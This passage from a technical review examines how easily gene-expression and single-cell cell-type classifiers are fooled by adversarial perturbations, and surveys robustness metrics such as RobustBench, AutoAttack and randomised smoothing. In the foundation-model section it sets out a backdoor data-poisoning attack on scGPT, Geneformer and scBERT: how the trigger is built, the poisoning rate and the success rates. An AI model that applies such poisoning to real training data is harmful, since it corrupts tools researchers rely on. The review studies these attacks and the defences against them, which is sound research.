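The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues correspond to weak patterns spread over thousands of genes. But a pattern that predicts labels on test samples from the same laboratory might be a batch effect. To check, a researcher could repeat Ilyas and colleagues' wrong-label experiment by training a new classifier on perturbed, mislabeled cells and testing it on unaltered cells from the same laboratory and from a different one. Good accuracy on both sets would suggest that the patterns are biological, while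 good accuracy only on cells from the same laboratory would suggest a batch effect. If the new classifier did poorly on both, the perturbations were probably exploiting quirks of the original classifier.

Theorems that assume each class is spread over the whole input space apply poorly to gene-expression data, because genes that vary together confine real profiles to a tiny part of that space. Fawzi and colleagues' argument about smooth generators may fit cells better than photographs, since a stem cell turns into another cell type through intermediate states, while a photograph of a cat does not gradually become one of a truck. If label flips were concentrated among intermediate cells, that would support this explanation, and many of the flips would not be errors.

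Neither a two-label linear classifier nor a random forest compresses genes into a crowded hidden layer, so superposition need not matter for them. If small perturbations flipped their labels as easily as those of neural networks trained on the same cells, superposition could not be the main cause.

It is harder to predict whether a perturbation that fools one gene-expression classifier will fool another, because classifiers trained on different patients may rely on different genes. The eight gene sets that Ein-Dor and colleagues found in one dataset share no genes, so an attacker who alters only the 70 genes in the first set cannot change the score of a classifier built on any of the others. But raising the expression of every gene linked to cell division could change the prognoses given by all eight classifiers, and the new prognoses might be correct.

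## What attacks on gene-expression classifiers have found

Few researchers have put these predictions to the test. Most of those who attacked gene-expression classifiers wanted to know whether the labels would flip at all, and they often allowed much larger changes than an image attack would. The broadest comparison comes from Fievet and colleagues, who in 2025 attacked five classifiers that identify cell types in different ways:

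- scType scores each cell type using a database of marker genes, which should be active or inactive in cells of that type.
- CHETAH works its way down a tree of cell types, using labelled reference cells as a guide.
- scAnnotatR uses one support vector machine per cell type and reads only a short list of genes.
- scRF is a random forest of 500 decision trees that can draw on every gene.
- scMLP is a small neural network that also takes every gene as input.

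They built the last two for the study. Their data were 2,700 blood cells from one healthy donor, about 10,000 cells from each of two breast-cancer metastases, and about 10,800 fetal kidney cells from six donors. Each metastasis came from a single patient, so the four datasets represent at most nine people.

The attacks altered every cell in a cluster (a group of similar cells) and succeeded only if the label of the whole cluster changed. For images, this would mean editing every cat photograph in a collection until the classifier labels the whole collection "dogs".

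### Switching single genes on and off

The simplest attack changes the expression of one gene throughout a cluster. Fievet and colleagues switch a gene off by setting its expression to the 1st percentile of its values, and on by setting it to the 99th. A milder version raises the gene's expression by five deciles. An extreme version imitates a processing error by replacing the expression value with a positive or negative number more than a hundred times as large as the dataset's maximum.

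Classifying a cluster can take 10 seconds, so testing 20,000 genes one by one would take about 55 hours. The search therefore divides the genes into 100 groups of 200 and alters all the genes in a group at once. If the label stays the same, the search drops the group. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half, repeating this until one gene is left. Eight halvings reduce 200 genes to one, so finding a vulnerable gene takes little more than 100 tests, or under 20 minutes.

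This shortcut can miss a gene that would flip the label by itself. If another gene in the same group pushes the score back, the search drops both. A count of zero in the table of results for nine types of blood cell therefore doesn't prove that no such gene exists.

| Classifier | Raised by five deciles | Switched on or off | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType | 7 | 185 | more than 1,500 |
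| CHETAH | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 0 | 6 | 80 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | about 200,000 |

Each of the last two columns covers roughly 247,000 possible attacks (about 13,700 genes × nine cell types × two kinds of change). Fewer than one in a thousand of the on-off changes flipped scType's label. None of them flipped the neural network's label, but about four in five of the extreme values did.

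In the most striking single-gene result, switching on ICAM1 in every naive B cell made scType label the cluster as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. This probably happened because scType's database lists ICAM1 as an endothelial marker. But B cells can also make ICAM1 when they become active, so the gene alone does not turn them into another cell type. The new ICAM1 value was within the gene's normal range, though a real cluster is very unlikely to have the same value in every cell.

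Some of the genes that flipped labels do not distinguish the cell types involved. Changing CAMKK2 made the neural network label CD8 T cells as monocytes, although the gene's activity did not differ significantly between the two (adjusted p = 0.21). This fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which a classifier puts weight on inputs that carry no information about the label. The support is weak, however, because changing a single gene flipped the network's labels only when the gene was set to an extreme value, and an extreme value can flip a label even if the gene's weight is tiny.

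### A label that survives almost any change

A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when the input no longer resembles anything with that label. To look for this, Fievet and colleagues altered as many genes as possible without changing a cluster's label. Their search starts by altering every gene. If the label changes, it splits the list in two and tests the parts. It adds each part that leaves the label unchanged to a set of genes that it can alter together, and keeps splitting the others. The genes left at the end, which the search cannot alter without changing the label, form the cluster's signature.

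scType still labelled the naive B cells correctly after the search had switched on 99.5% of the genes. Only nine genes had to keep their original values. Nine is 0.5% of 1,800 genes but less than 0.1% of 13,700, so the percentage probably refers to a preselected set of genes and not to all those measured. In a later test on B cells from the half of the data set aside for testing, the signature had 27 genes.

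No real B cell has nearly all its genes switched on, but scType keeps the B-cell label for such an input because it uses only marker genes. This also explains why changing a single marker can flip the label. The result resembles Gupta and Adami's false replicators, since in both cases the classifier confidently labels inputs unlike any real member of the class.

The other classifiers had the same weakness. Each had at least one combination of cell type and change for which the search could alter every gene in every cell without changing the label. In one set of tests on the lymph-node metastasis, the signatures had 793 genes for CHETAH and 4,506 for the random forest.

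Fievet and colleagues count a long signature as a sign of robustness because the label then depends on many genes. But this also gives an attacker more genes to target. For scType, longer signatures went with more successful single-gene attacks (rank correlation 0.66). A classifier that reacts to more of the profile may therefore be harder to fool with nonsense input but easier to fool with small edits.

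### Many genes at once

The toolkit's cluster-based gradient search changes one gene after another and keeps the changes. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on models without a usable gradient. It starts from a list of genes ranked by how much they differ between cell types, and treats each gene as follows:

1. Raise the gene in each cell and record how the scores of the cluster's current label and the runner-up change.
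2. Subtract the change in the current label's score from the change in the runner-up's. If the current label falls from 0.70 to 0.66 and the runner-up rises from 0.20 to 0.23, the result is 0.03 − (−0.04) = 0.07.
3. Raise the gene if the result is positive, lower it if the result is negative, and leave it alone if the result is zero.
4. Classify the cluster again, and stop if the runner-up has become its label.

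Two settings, α and ε, control the size of each step. Raising a gene's expression changes a positive value x to (1 + α)·x + ε. Here ε is a fixed amount added to one gene's value, whereas for images ε limits the change to every input.

Even the smaller steps in the study are large in biological terms. The gene from the first section, with 4 of the 5,000 molecules captured from a cell, has a logarithmic value of 2.20. One step with α = ε = 0.5 raises it to 3.80, equivalent to about 22 molecules. With α = ε = 10, the value would be 34, which is impossible because the maximum is 9.21, reached when every captured molecule comes from the same gene.

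The table gives the number of genes that the search altered before the cluster's label changed.

| Cluster | scAnnotatR, α = ε = 0.5 | Neural network, α = ε = 0.5 | Neural network, α = ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells (blood) | 10 | 151 | 3 |
| Vessel smooth muscle cells (lymph node) | 17 | 2,121 | 43 |
| Mesenchymal cells (kidney) | 20 | 1,109 | 55 |
| Macrophages (liver) | 28 | 1,806 | 65 |

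scAnnotatR looks far more fragile than the network, but the comparison is uneven. Fievet and colleagues used the same ranking method to choose the genes that scAnnotatR reads and to decide which genes the attack tries first. The attack therefore starts with genes that scAnnotatR is likely to use. The network reads everything, and the altered genes made up only about 1% to 8% of its inputs.

The network behaved roughly like a nearly linear classifier, whose score depends on the total of the weighted changes. Counting only the fixed part of each step, the total change was 76, 1,061, 555 and 903 with small steps, and 30, 430, 550 and 650 with large ones. The large steps were twenty times the size of the small ones, but the corresponding totals differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

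By the same count, scAnnotatR's totals were 5 to 14, which is 15 to 125 times smaller than the network's. These figures don't support Fievet and colleagues' suggestion that the total change needed did not differ drastically between types of model.

This search also flipped labels from the random forest, which no single-gene attack had done. With α = ε = 1, flipping the label of one monocyte cluster required changing 4 genes for scType, 9 for scAnnotatR, 290 for the forest and 296 for the network. Changing up to 500 genes by multiplication alone (ε = 0) did not flip the label for the forest or the network, probably because so many values are zero and stay zero when multiplied.

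The new labels also vary in how wrong they are. scAnnotatR relabelled the liver macrophages as malignant cells, which would be a serious error in a cancer sample. It relabelled the kidney's mesenchymal cells as "kidney cell", which is vague but hardly false. The network labelled the liver macrophages as monocytes, the cells from which many macrophages develop.

### Earlier gradient attacks on single cells

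Two years earlier, Sadria and colleagues had used the standard image attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, on neural networks that identify cell types. They began with 2,700 simulated cells of nine types, each with 1,200 genes, because a simulator provides the correct labels and identifies the genes that matter. The network labelled 98.2% of the cells correctly before the attacks and as few as 30% after them.

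The perturbations were large, with an ε of 1 to 1.2. If preprocessing scaled each gene to a standard deviation of 1, moving all 1,200 genes by 1.2 would shift a cell by an L2 distance of about 42, while two randomly chosen cells would typically be about 49 apart. Cells of one type probably have similar gradients and would move together, so groups of cells could still look separate on a two-dimensional map, as they did here, even after a very large shift.

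To make the network more robust, the researchers added 2,700 attacked cells to the 2,700 originals and trained it again. Accuracy under attack rose to almost 100%. They appear to have computed the attacked cells from the original network. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it instead computes new attacks against the current network at every step. If the test cells also came from attacks on the original network, the result shows that the retrained network classifies cells correctly despite those perturbations, but an attacker could still compute new ones that fool it. The method also helped with three cell types that the researchers had made rare by removing 75% to 85% of their cells.

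Adversarial training also changed which genes the network relied on. After it, six methods for finding the inputs that influence a network identified more of the simulator's 65 key genes for most cell types. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network drop weak patterns in favour of stronger ones. The full list of key genes isn't known for real mouse brain cells, but 50 of the 59 top genes had a known role in the relevant cell type or in the development of neurons.

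Sadria and colleagues then attacked two published methods. The first, SingleCellNet, uses a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so they replaced the forest with a support vector machine. The attack greatly reduced the modified classifier's performance on mouse lung cells, but this is weak evidence about the published version. The second method was a neural network that sorts human brain cells into 75 types. They kept its original design, and the fast gradient sign method sharply reduced its F1 score for every type. The F1 score accounts for both missed cells and false alarms.

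### Copying values from misclassified samples

In 2024, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi designed an attack that needs no gradient and uses realistic values. They trained a random forest, XGBoost (another tree method) and three neural networks on two tasks. One was to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in 18,673 samples, using about 2,900 genes. The other was the COVID-19 task from the previous section, using 2,000 genes per cell.

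The attack first ranks the genes with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. It then finds the misclassified sample most similar to the one being altered, and moves the chosen genes almost all the way to that sample's values, so that the altered profile will resemble one the classifier gets wrong without any tampering.

Altering any single gene had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy began to fall steeply after the attack had altered about 400 genes, which is 14% of the inputs in the tumour data and 20% in the COVID-19 data. Because the attack copies values from another sample, each change can be as large as the difference in that gene's expression between two people's tumours.

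In one variation, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi replaced values in a sample with values from correctly classified samples of the opposite class. This attack worked especially well on XGBoost, but its success is hard to interpret. A normal profile with hundreds of its most informative values replaced by a tumour's may describe a tumour, in which case the classifier would be right to change its label.

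Giving randomly chosen genes random values from anywhere in the allowed range also flipped labels. Random noise on images rarely does this at the sizes used in adversarial attacks. The difference is probably due to the size of the change, since a random value can move a gene's expression across its whole range.

But random values were easier to detect. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi treated each dataset as a signal and compared its frequency spectrum before and after the attack. Identical spectra would have a similarity score of 1. On the tumour data, the copied values scored about 0.9 and the random ones about 0.004. The spectrum depends on the order in which the genes are listed, so a high score does not show that the altered profiles are biologically plausible.

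For comparison, they ran four standard attacks. The table gives the range of accuracy after each attack across the three networks or the two tree methods. Both gradient attacks could change each gene's expression value by up to a quarter of its full range.

| Attack | Tumours, networks | Tumours, trees | COVID-19, networks | COVID-19, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.1–18.6% | not applicable | 0.1–0.2% | not applicable |
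| Auto-PGD | 0.1–12.1% | not applicable | 0.1–32.3% | not applicable |
| ZOO (estimates slopes from outputs) | 99.2–99.5% | 97.3–99.4% | 78.2–91.6% | 97.4–99.2% |
| Pixel attack (changes few inputs) | 98.7–99.3% | 99.2–99.4% | 90.2–98.6% | 97.9–99.3% |

The networks were extremely vulnerable to an attacker who could compute their gradients. The high accuracies under ZOO therefore show mainly that its search failed, especially since Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi had modified some of the attacks to run faster. Auto-PGD also underperformed once. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, but Auto-PGD left the transformer network with 32.3% accuracy on the COVID-19 data, while the single-step method left it with 0.1% under the same budget.

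### Moving one tissue's profile to another

Targonski, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*, used methods from adversarial attacks to study disease. They trained a generator, a neural network that takes a tissue's expression profile and outputs a perturbation that moves the profile towards a target class. Training pushed the generator to keep the perturbation small and to produce an altered profile that a classifier assigns to the target class, that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, and that lies near a typical profile of the target tissue.

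The generator made the classifier assign the target label to 99.8% to 100% of samples, in tests with 53 tissue types and sets of 36 to 4,386 genes. Targonski and colleagues note that the classifier was fairly simple and had no defences. They also did not require the perturbations to be small, because turning one tissue's profile into another's may take a large change. Expression values ran from 0 to 1, and the generator could add or subtract up to 1, enough to move any gene's value to either end of the range.

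The altered profiles grouped with real samples of the target tissue. When the target was heart muscle, the generator tended to raise the same genes whatever the starting tissue. The 20 most strongly raised genes from each of 53 transformations together included only 85 different genes, many of them involved in muscle contraction. If a profile has acquired the expression pattern of heart muscle, the label "heart" is reasonable, so the near-perfect success rate is poor evidence that the classifier is fragile.

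The generator may still have exploited quirks of the classifier. For one patient's kidney tumour, it identified 418 genes as less active than in normal tissue and 444 as more active. A standard statistical comparison of many tumours gave the same result for 85% of the first group but only 34% of the second. Targonski and colleagues interpret the unmatched genes as possible features of that patient's cancer, but changing some of them could only have helped to move the classifier's score. Testing the altered profiles on an independently trained classifier would help to distinguish between these explanations. Targonski and colleagues considered tests across many network designs unnecessary, citing Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples are similar across models.

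### Thresholds, weights and marker lists

The differences between model types mostly follow from how each combines its inputs. Once a gene's value has crossed a threshold in a decision tree, raising it further has no effect on that test. Fievet and colleagues use this to explain why the random forest and CHETAH hardly reacted to extreme values. This explanation fits the random forest better than CHETAH, whose tree divides cell types into groups rather than testing genes against thresholds.

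A forest also combines the votes of many trees. In the blood data, the gene for each split was picked from only 117 randomly drawn genes out of about 13,700, so any one gene probably appears in few of the 500 trees and can change few votes. An attacker has to push the expression levels of many genes past the trees' thresholds, which is why the gradient search had to change 290 genes.

The tree methods that Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi tested behaved similarly. Their accuracy stopped falling after the attack copied 500 to 600 genes on the tumour data and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 data, while the networks' accuracy kept falling. But random values greatly reduced the trees' accuracy, probably because they put many genes on the wrong side of a threshold at once.

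A neural network multiplies each input value by a weight, and nothing limits the result at the input. With a weight of 0.01, a gene contributes 0.02 when its value is 2 and 10 when its value is 1,000. One corrupted gene can therefore outweigh hundreds of normal ones. The same multiplication lets many small changes add up, so the network also failed when the search altered hundreds of genes moderately. Limiting each input to its normal range would prevent failures caused by one extreme value, but not those caused by many moderate changes.

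scType bases its decision on a few marker genes, so it is easy to fool by changing those genes and almost impossible to fool by changing others. scAnnotatR also uses few genes but combines them with learned weights, and only six on-off changes fooled it, compared with 185 for scType. The number of genes a classifier uses therefore does not by itself determine how easily one gene can flip a label.

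These explanations come from five classifiers, one or two of each type, and all the single-gene counts in the table come from one donor's blood. A network trained on more people, or a forest with different settings, could rank differently.

### Foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer

Many newer tools start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general patterns from a huge collection of cells and is then fine-tuned for a task such as labelling cell types. *LLM4Cell* (2025), a survey of these models, reports that scGPT, scBERT and similar models label cells in large reference collections with high accuracy. Few published studies test whether small changes to a cell's profile can flip the labels these models assign. *RobustCell* (2026) proposes a framework for attacking and defending models of gene-expression data, which suggests that researchers are starting to study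 this question.

The clearest results for scGPT and Geneformer concern a different threat, the backdoor attack, in which someone alters part of the training data so that the finished model behaves normally except on inputs containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Unveiling potential threats*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned scGPT on human pancreas cells after altering the data for 5% of them. In each altered cell, they set every expression value below 2 to zero, randomly changed the others, and replaced the correct label with one chosen cell type.

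The tampered model labelled 96.2% of normal test cells correctly, compared with 96.8% for a clean version, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the tampering. But it gave the attacker's chosen label to 97.6% of cells with the trigger. Versions of the attack on Geneformer and scBERT succeeded on 100% of cells with the trigger, again with almost no effect on normal accuracy.

The success rates of backdoor attacks do not measure sensitivity to small perturbations, because the attacker must first influence the training and the trigger can erase many of a cell's weaker signals. *OmicsDefense*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a defence that filters out tampered training samples. Across seven foundation models and two datasets, the defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by an average of 98.7%. Filtering the training data does not stop perturbations computed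 after training.

Many papers on "genomic" foundation models concern DNA sequences, so they can also mislead here. *GenoArmory* (2025) and *SafeGenes* (2025) both test attacks on sequence models. The success rates of these attacks do not carry over to scGPT or Geneformer, because a sequence has letters instead of activity levels, and changing a single letter can have real biological consequences.

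### Changing a label without changing the cell

Many labelling tools adjust a cell's label to agree with the cells around it. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) showed in *CohortHijack* that an attacker can exploit this by deleting other cells and leaving the target cell untouched.

In the main setup, the final score for each label is the cell's own probability plus the average probability among its 25 nearest neighbours, weighted toward the more confident ones. Suppose a cell's own probabilities are 0.45 for type A and 0.55 for type B, and its neighbours average 0.60 and 0.40. The totals are 1.05 and 0.95, so the label is A. If someone deletes a few type A neighbours, more distant cells take their place. If the neighbours then average 0.50 for each type, the totals become 0.95 and 1.05, and the label changes to B.

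Vashagh and Vashagh tested how deleting cells changes a classifier's labels, using blood cells and Paul15, a set of developing blood cells from mouse bone marrow. They targeted cells with correct but relatively uncertain labels, so their rates do not apply to all cells. For a support vector machine on Paul15, deleting a random 5% of the cells changed 1.6% of the target labels. Deleting the same number from the target's own class changed 17.4%. Searching for the most damaging deletions changed 24.3%, and the successful attacks typically removed only 0.64% of the cells.

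Labels for the other blood cells were more stable. Deleting 5% of the cells changed at most 5.7% of the labels. Developing cells form a continuum between types, which may explain the difference. That would fit the earlier prediction that label flips would concentrate among intermediate cells, but two datasets are too few to confirm it.

Vashagh and Vashagh then tested CellTypist, a published tool that groups similar cells and gives each group its most common label. For cells whose own label disagreed with their group's, deleting a random 1% of the sample changed 27% of final labels, and deleting each cell's nearest neighbors changed 47%. For cells whose two labels agreed, the rates were 4% and 3%. The deletions never changed the label CellTypist first gave each cell. They tested only 30 target cells of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

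### Tampering or ordinary error

For expression values, ordinary error is a more realistic concern than deliberate tampering. To flip a label by editing a profile, an attacker needs access to the data between sequencing and classification. Someone with that access could often swap two samples or change the reported result without computing a perturbation. Tampering is more plausible where people reuse files from strangers. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi point out that anyone could download an open dataset, alter it and upload it again, and the backdoor attacks use the same route. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one a trusted publisher provides. This reveals changes made after publication, but not problems already in the published file.

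Ordinary errors can also change labels without a deliberate attack. Analysts routinely delete low-quality cells, and the CellTypist results show that losing a random 1% of cells can change the labels of ambiguous ones. A processing fault that leaves one gene with an extreme value could mislead a neural network, although routine filtering should catch it. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) cites evidence that widely used foundation models can perform worse when the dataset or measuring platform changes, and that simpler methods sometimes outperform them.

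None of the gene-editing attacks shows how often such errors flip labels in practice, because real errors are not selected to do the most damage. An error in one random gene would seldom change scType's label, given how few of the possible on-off changes did. A batch effect is a more serious concern because it can shift many genes in every cell of a cluster, much as the cluster attacks do. To measure the risk, researchers could process the same tissue in two laboratories, add the average difference between them to each cluster, and count how many labels change.

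Tests with random errors are easier to run but cover less. *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes one that randomly knocks out genes in the test cells to imitate sequencing faults. These knockouts resemble dropout but not the systematic shift of a batch effect.

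## How noise tolerance is measured and compared between domains

Researchers report robustness as percentages, distances, gene counts and curves. Some of these measures are based on the worst change within a limit and others on the average effect of random changes, so a classifier can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Robust accuracy at a fixed budget

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly whatever perturbation an attacker adds within a stated limit. An input that it mislabels without any attack counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact share is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier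 still labels correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that works, so the measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that puts every entry through the same attacks. Its budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sister CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each only on the inputs that survived the ones before:

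1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search with a loss built from ratios of score differences.
3. FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

The ratio loss deals with the flat gradients that Carlini and Wagner found when they used softmax probabilities. It divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4 = 0.5, and scores of 50, 30 and 10 give the same result. Softmax would turn the larger scores into probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the gradient almost vanishes.

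AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Averaging over the attacks would overstate robustness. If two attacks each fool 40% of the images and no image falls to both, the average robust accuracy is 60%, but only 20% of the images withstand an attacker who can try both. Croce and colleagues repeat this criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, which reported averages.

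Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change the input. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% for the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard and 76.4% for the 20 on the L2 leaderboard. The two groups contain different networks, but the L2 budget is also much tighter in one respect. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value by 8/255, which gives an L2 length of 1.74, while the L2 budget is only 0.5. However, the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Bunzel also criticizes papers for rarely stating how accurate a comparable undefended network would be, so readers can't see how much accuracy was given up for robustness.

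In August 2026, Durgule tested three small networks on Fashion-MNIST at two L-infinity budgets, using PGD.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Anyone who tested only at 0.1 would rate the two defended networks about equal. At 0.2, one of them is nearly useless.

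### Why a failed attack proves little

Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that most of the defences they examined had merely made gradients unusable. RobustBench's rules are meant to exclude such defences by admitting only classifiers that have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Its software also flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack designed for a particular entry. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries of 2021, evaluations that added another attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. This agreement is reassuring, but the evaluations all used AutoAttack, so they could all miss the same weaknesses.

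The rules exclude many gene-expression classifiers, including random forests, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD would fail on a forest, and a careless report would then list the forest's robust accuracy as close to its ordinary accuracy. Attacks that use only a model's outputs can work on forests, but Croce and colleagues consider them weaker than gradient attacks, so the upper bounds they give on robust accuracy are probably looser for forests than for networks.

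Durgule also examined whether the change in loss during an attack gives more information than the final result. Over 20 steps at ε = 0.1, the average loss of the two defended networks rose to 0.388 and 0.440, a small difference compared with the gap of 60 percentage points in their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. Durgule concludes that a slow, smooth rise in the loss does not prove robustness. But the networks are almost equally robust at ε = 0.1, where Durgule recorded the losses, so similar curves are to be expected. The results do show that a loss curve at one perturbation budget can't predict robustness at a larger one. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so even the 68.2% could fall under a stronger attack.

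### The median distance to the boundary

A researcher can search for the shortest perturbation that flips each test input's label and report the median length, instead of fixing a budget. Inputs that the classifier already mislabels count as zero. The median is then the budget at which robust accuracy drops to about half.

Suppose two classifiers label the same five images correctly. The boundary distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for classifier P, and 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 for classifier Q.

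| Classifier | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Robust accuracy at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |

P has the larger median distance, although two of its five images are very easy to attack. A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, drawn from all the distances, shows both.

The median is more practical than the mean when a search fails on a few inputs. The researcher can treat those distances as very large, and the exact value chosen affects only the mean. But each distance found is still an upper bound, because a shorter perturbation may exist.

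### Flip rates, noise curves and corruption error

Liu and Fang (2025), in *PRG4CNN*, distinguish three kinds of robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if no perturbation in a given range changes its prediction, and globally robust if that holds for every input. Probabilistic robustness only requires the prediction to stay correct with a high enough probability. Liu and Fang consider local robustness too strict when nobody is trying to cause an error.

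To estimate the probability of a flip, a researcher adds many random perturbations to an input and counts how often the label changes. For a flat boundary at distance r and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value, the exact answer is

probability of a flip = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the label flips 2.3% of the time. With σ = 0.1, it flips about three times in ten million. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 14, and yet it rarely crosses a boundary only 0.5 away.

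A few noise draws can't establish that a flip rate is low. If n independent draws produce no flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit applies to the brain scans whose labels random noise never flipped.

Many applied papers plot accuracy against noise instead. *Transfer learning with Bayesian optimization for colorectal cancer histopathology classification* (2026) uses a typical method for images. It scales pixels to between 0 and 1, adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20, and clips values outside that range. Clipping weakens the noise in very dark and very bright areas, so a slide with a white background receives less noise than stated.

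Accuracy can also stay the same when noise changes labels. If noise corrects five wrong labels and makes five correct ones wrong, a flip rate would include all ten changes, while accuracy would include only the net effect, which is zero.

ImageNet-C replaces simple noise with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, the corruption error compares a classifier with AlexNet, the older network whose perturbed images all came out as "ostrich":

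corruption error = sum of the classifier's five error rates ÷ sum of AlexNet's five error rates

The main score, mean corruption error, divides a classifier's error rate on each of 15 kinds of corruption by AlexNet's and averages the results, so lower is better. RobustBench's corruption leaderboard uses average accuracy instead, which can rank classifiers differently. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 90% of noisy images and 60% of brightened ones, classifier X mislabels 50% and 30%, and classifier Y mislabels 60% and 20%. X and Y both have an average error of 40%, but over these two corruptions the mean corruption error is 0.53 for X and 0.50 for Y, because dividing by AlexNet's error rates gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors.

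A classifier can fail completely on one kind of corruption and still score well on either average. Both averages also favor a classifier that is more accurate on clean images, even if corruption makes it lose as many correct labels as the others. Subtracting each classifier's clean error first removes that advantage.

### A radius with a guarantee

Attacks give upper bounds on robustness. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, but for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most frequent label. If the original classifier gives label A to the noisy copies with probability at least pA and every other label with probability at most pB, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

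R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so it turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve. For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 2.326σ. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.58.

If 99% of the noisy copies of an input receive label A, the input must move at least 2.326σ before that share falls to half, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. This minimum comes from the worst case. Many differently shaped regions could receive label A and contain 99% of the copies, but a region with a flat boundary loses its share fastest as the input moves toward that boundary. When 1% of the copies fall beyond a flat boundary, it is 2.326σ from the input, and the share falls to half when the input reaches it.

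More noise does not necessarily give a larger radius, because it also makes the original classifier less consistent. If raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers pA from 0.99 to 0.80 and raises pB to 0.20, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.42.

The probabilities are also estimated from a finite number of draws, so a careful calculation replaces pA with a high-confidence lower bound. If 1,000 draws all give label A, the 99.9% lower bound is 0.9931, and R cannot exceed 2.46σ. With 100,000 draws that all give label A, the maximum R rises only to 3.81σ. A very robust input and a moderately robust one can therefore receive the same certificate.

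Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs with a correct label and a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy lies between this figure and its accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their benchmark because these lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy.

An L2 radius also covers a large change in one feature but only a small change in every feature at once. For an expression profile in log2 units, where each unit is a doubling, σ = 1 and pA = 0.99 give a radius of 2.33. This covers a fivefold change in any single gene, but only a 1.1% change in each gene if all 20,000 move equally.

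### Noise tests on expression profiles

Mostavi, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural network models for cancer type prediction based on gene expression*, plotted accuracy against noise level for two networks that recognise 33 types of tumour with about 95% accuracy. They used log2 expression levels for the 7,091 genes that remained after they removed those with low average expression or little variation. They added Gaussian noise to each gene in the test samples, with a standard deviation from 0 to 500% of that gene's average level, and replaced negative results with zero. The accuracy of both networks hardly changed until the noise reached 75%, and then fell gradually.

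Noise of 75% is large. For a gene that averages 4 log2 units, it has a standard deviation of 3 units, enough to multiply or divide the gene's activity by eight. The networks can probably tolerate it because the noise is independent in each gene and largely cancels over thousands of genes, while tumours from different organs differ in many genes at once. The curve is therefore a poor predictor of how well the networks tolerate deliberately chosen perturbations or batch effects, which do not cancel.

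The added noise also differs from real measurement error. It is largest for the most active genes, but counting noise on a log scale is smallest for those genes. Replacing negative values with zero also biases readings upward. If a gene is silent in one tissue but averages 4 units over all samples, noise at 75% raises its average reading in that tissue from 0 to 1.2.

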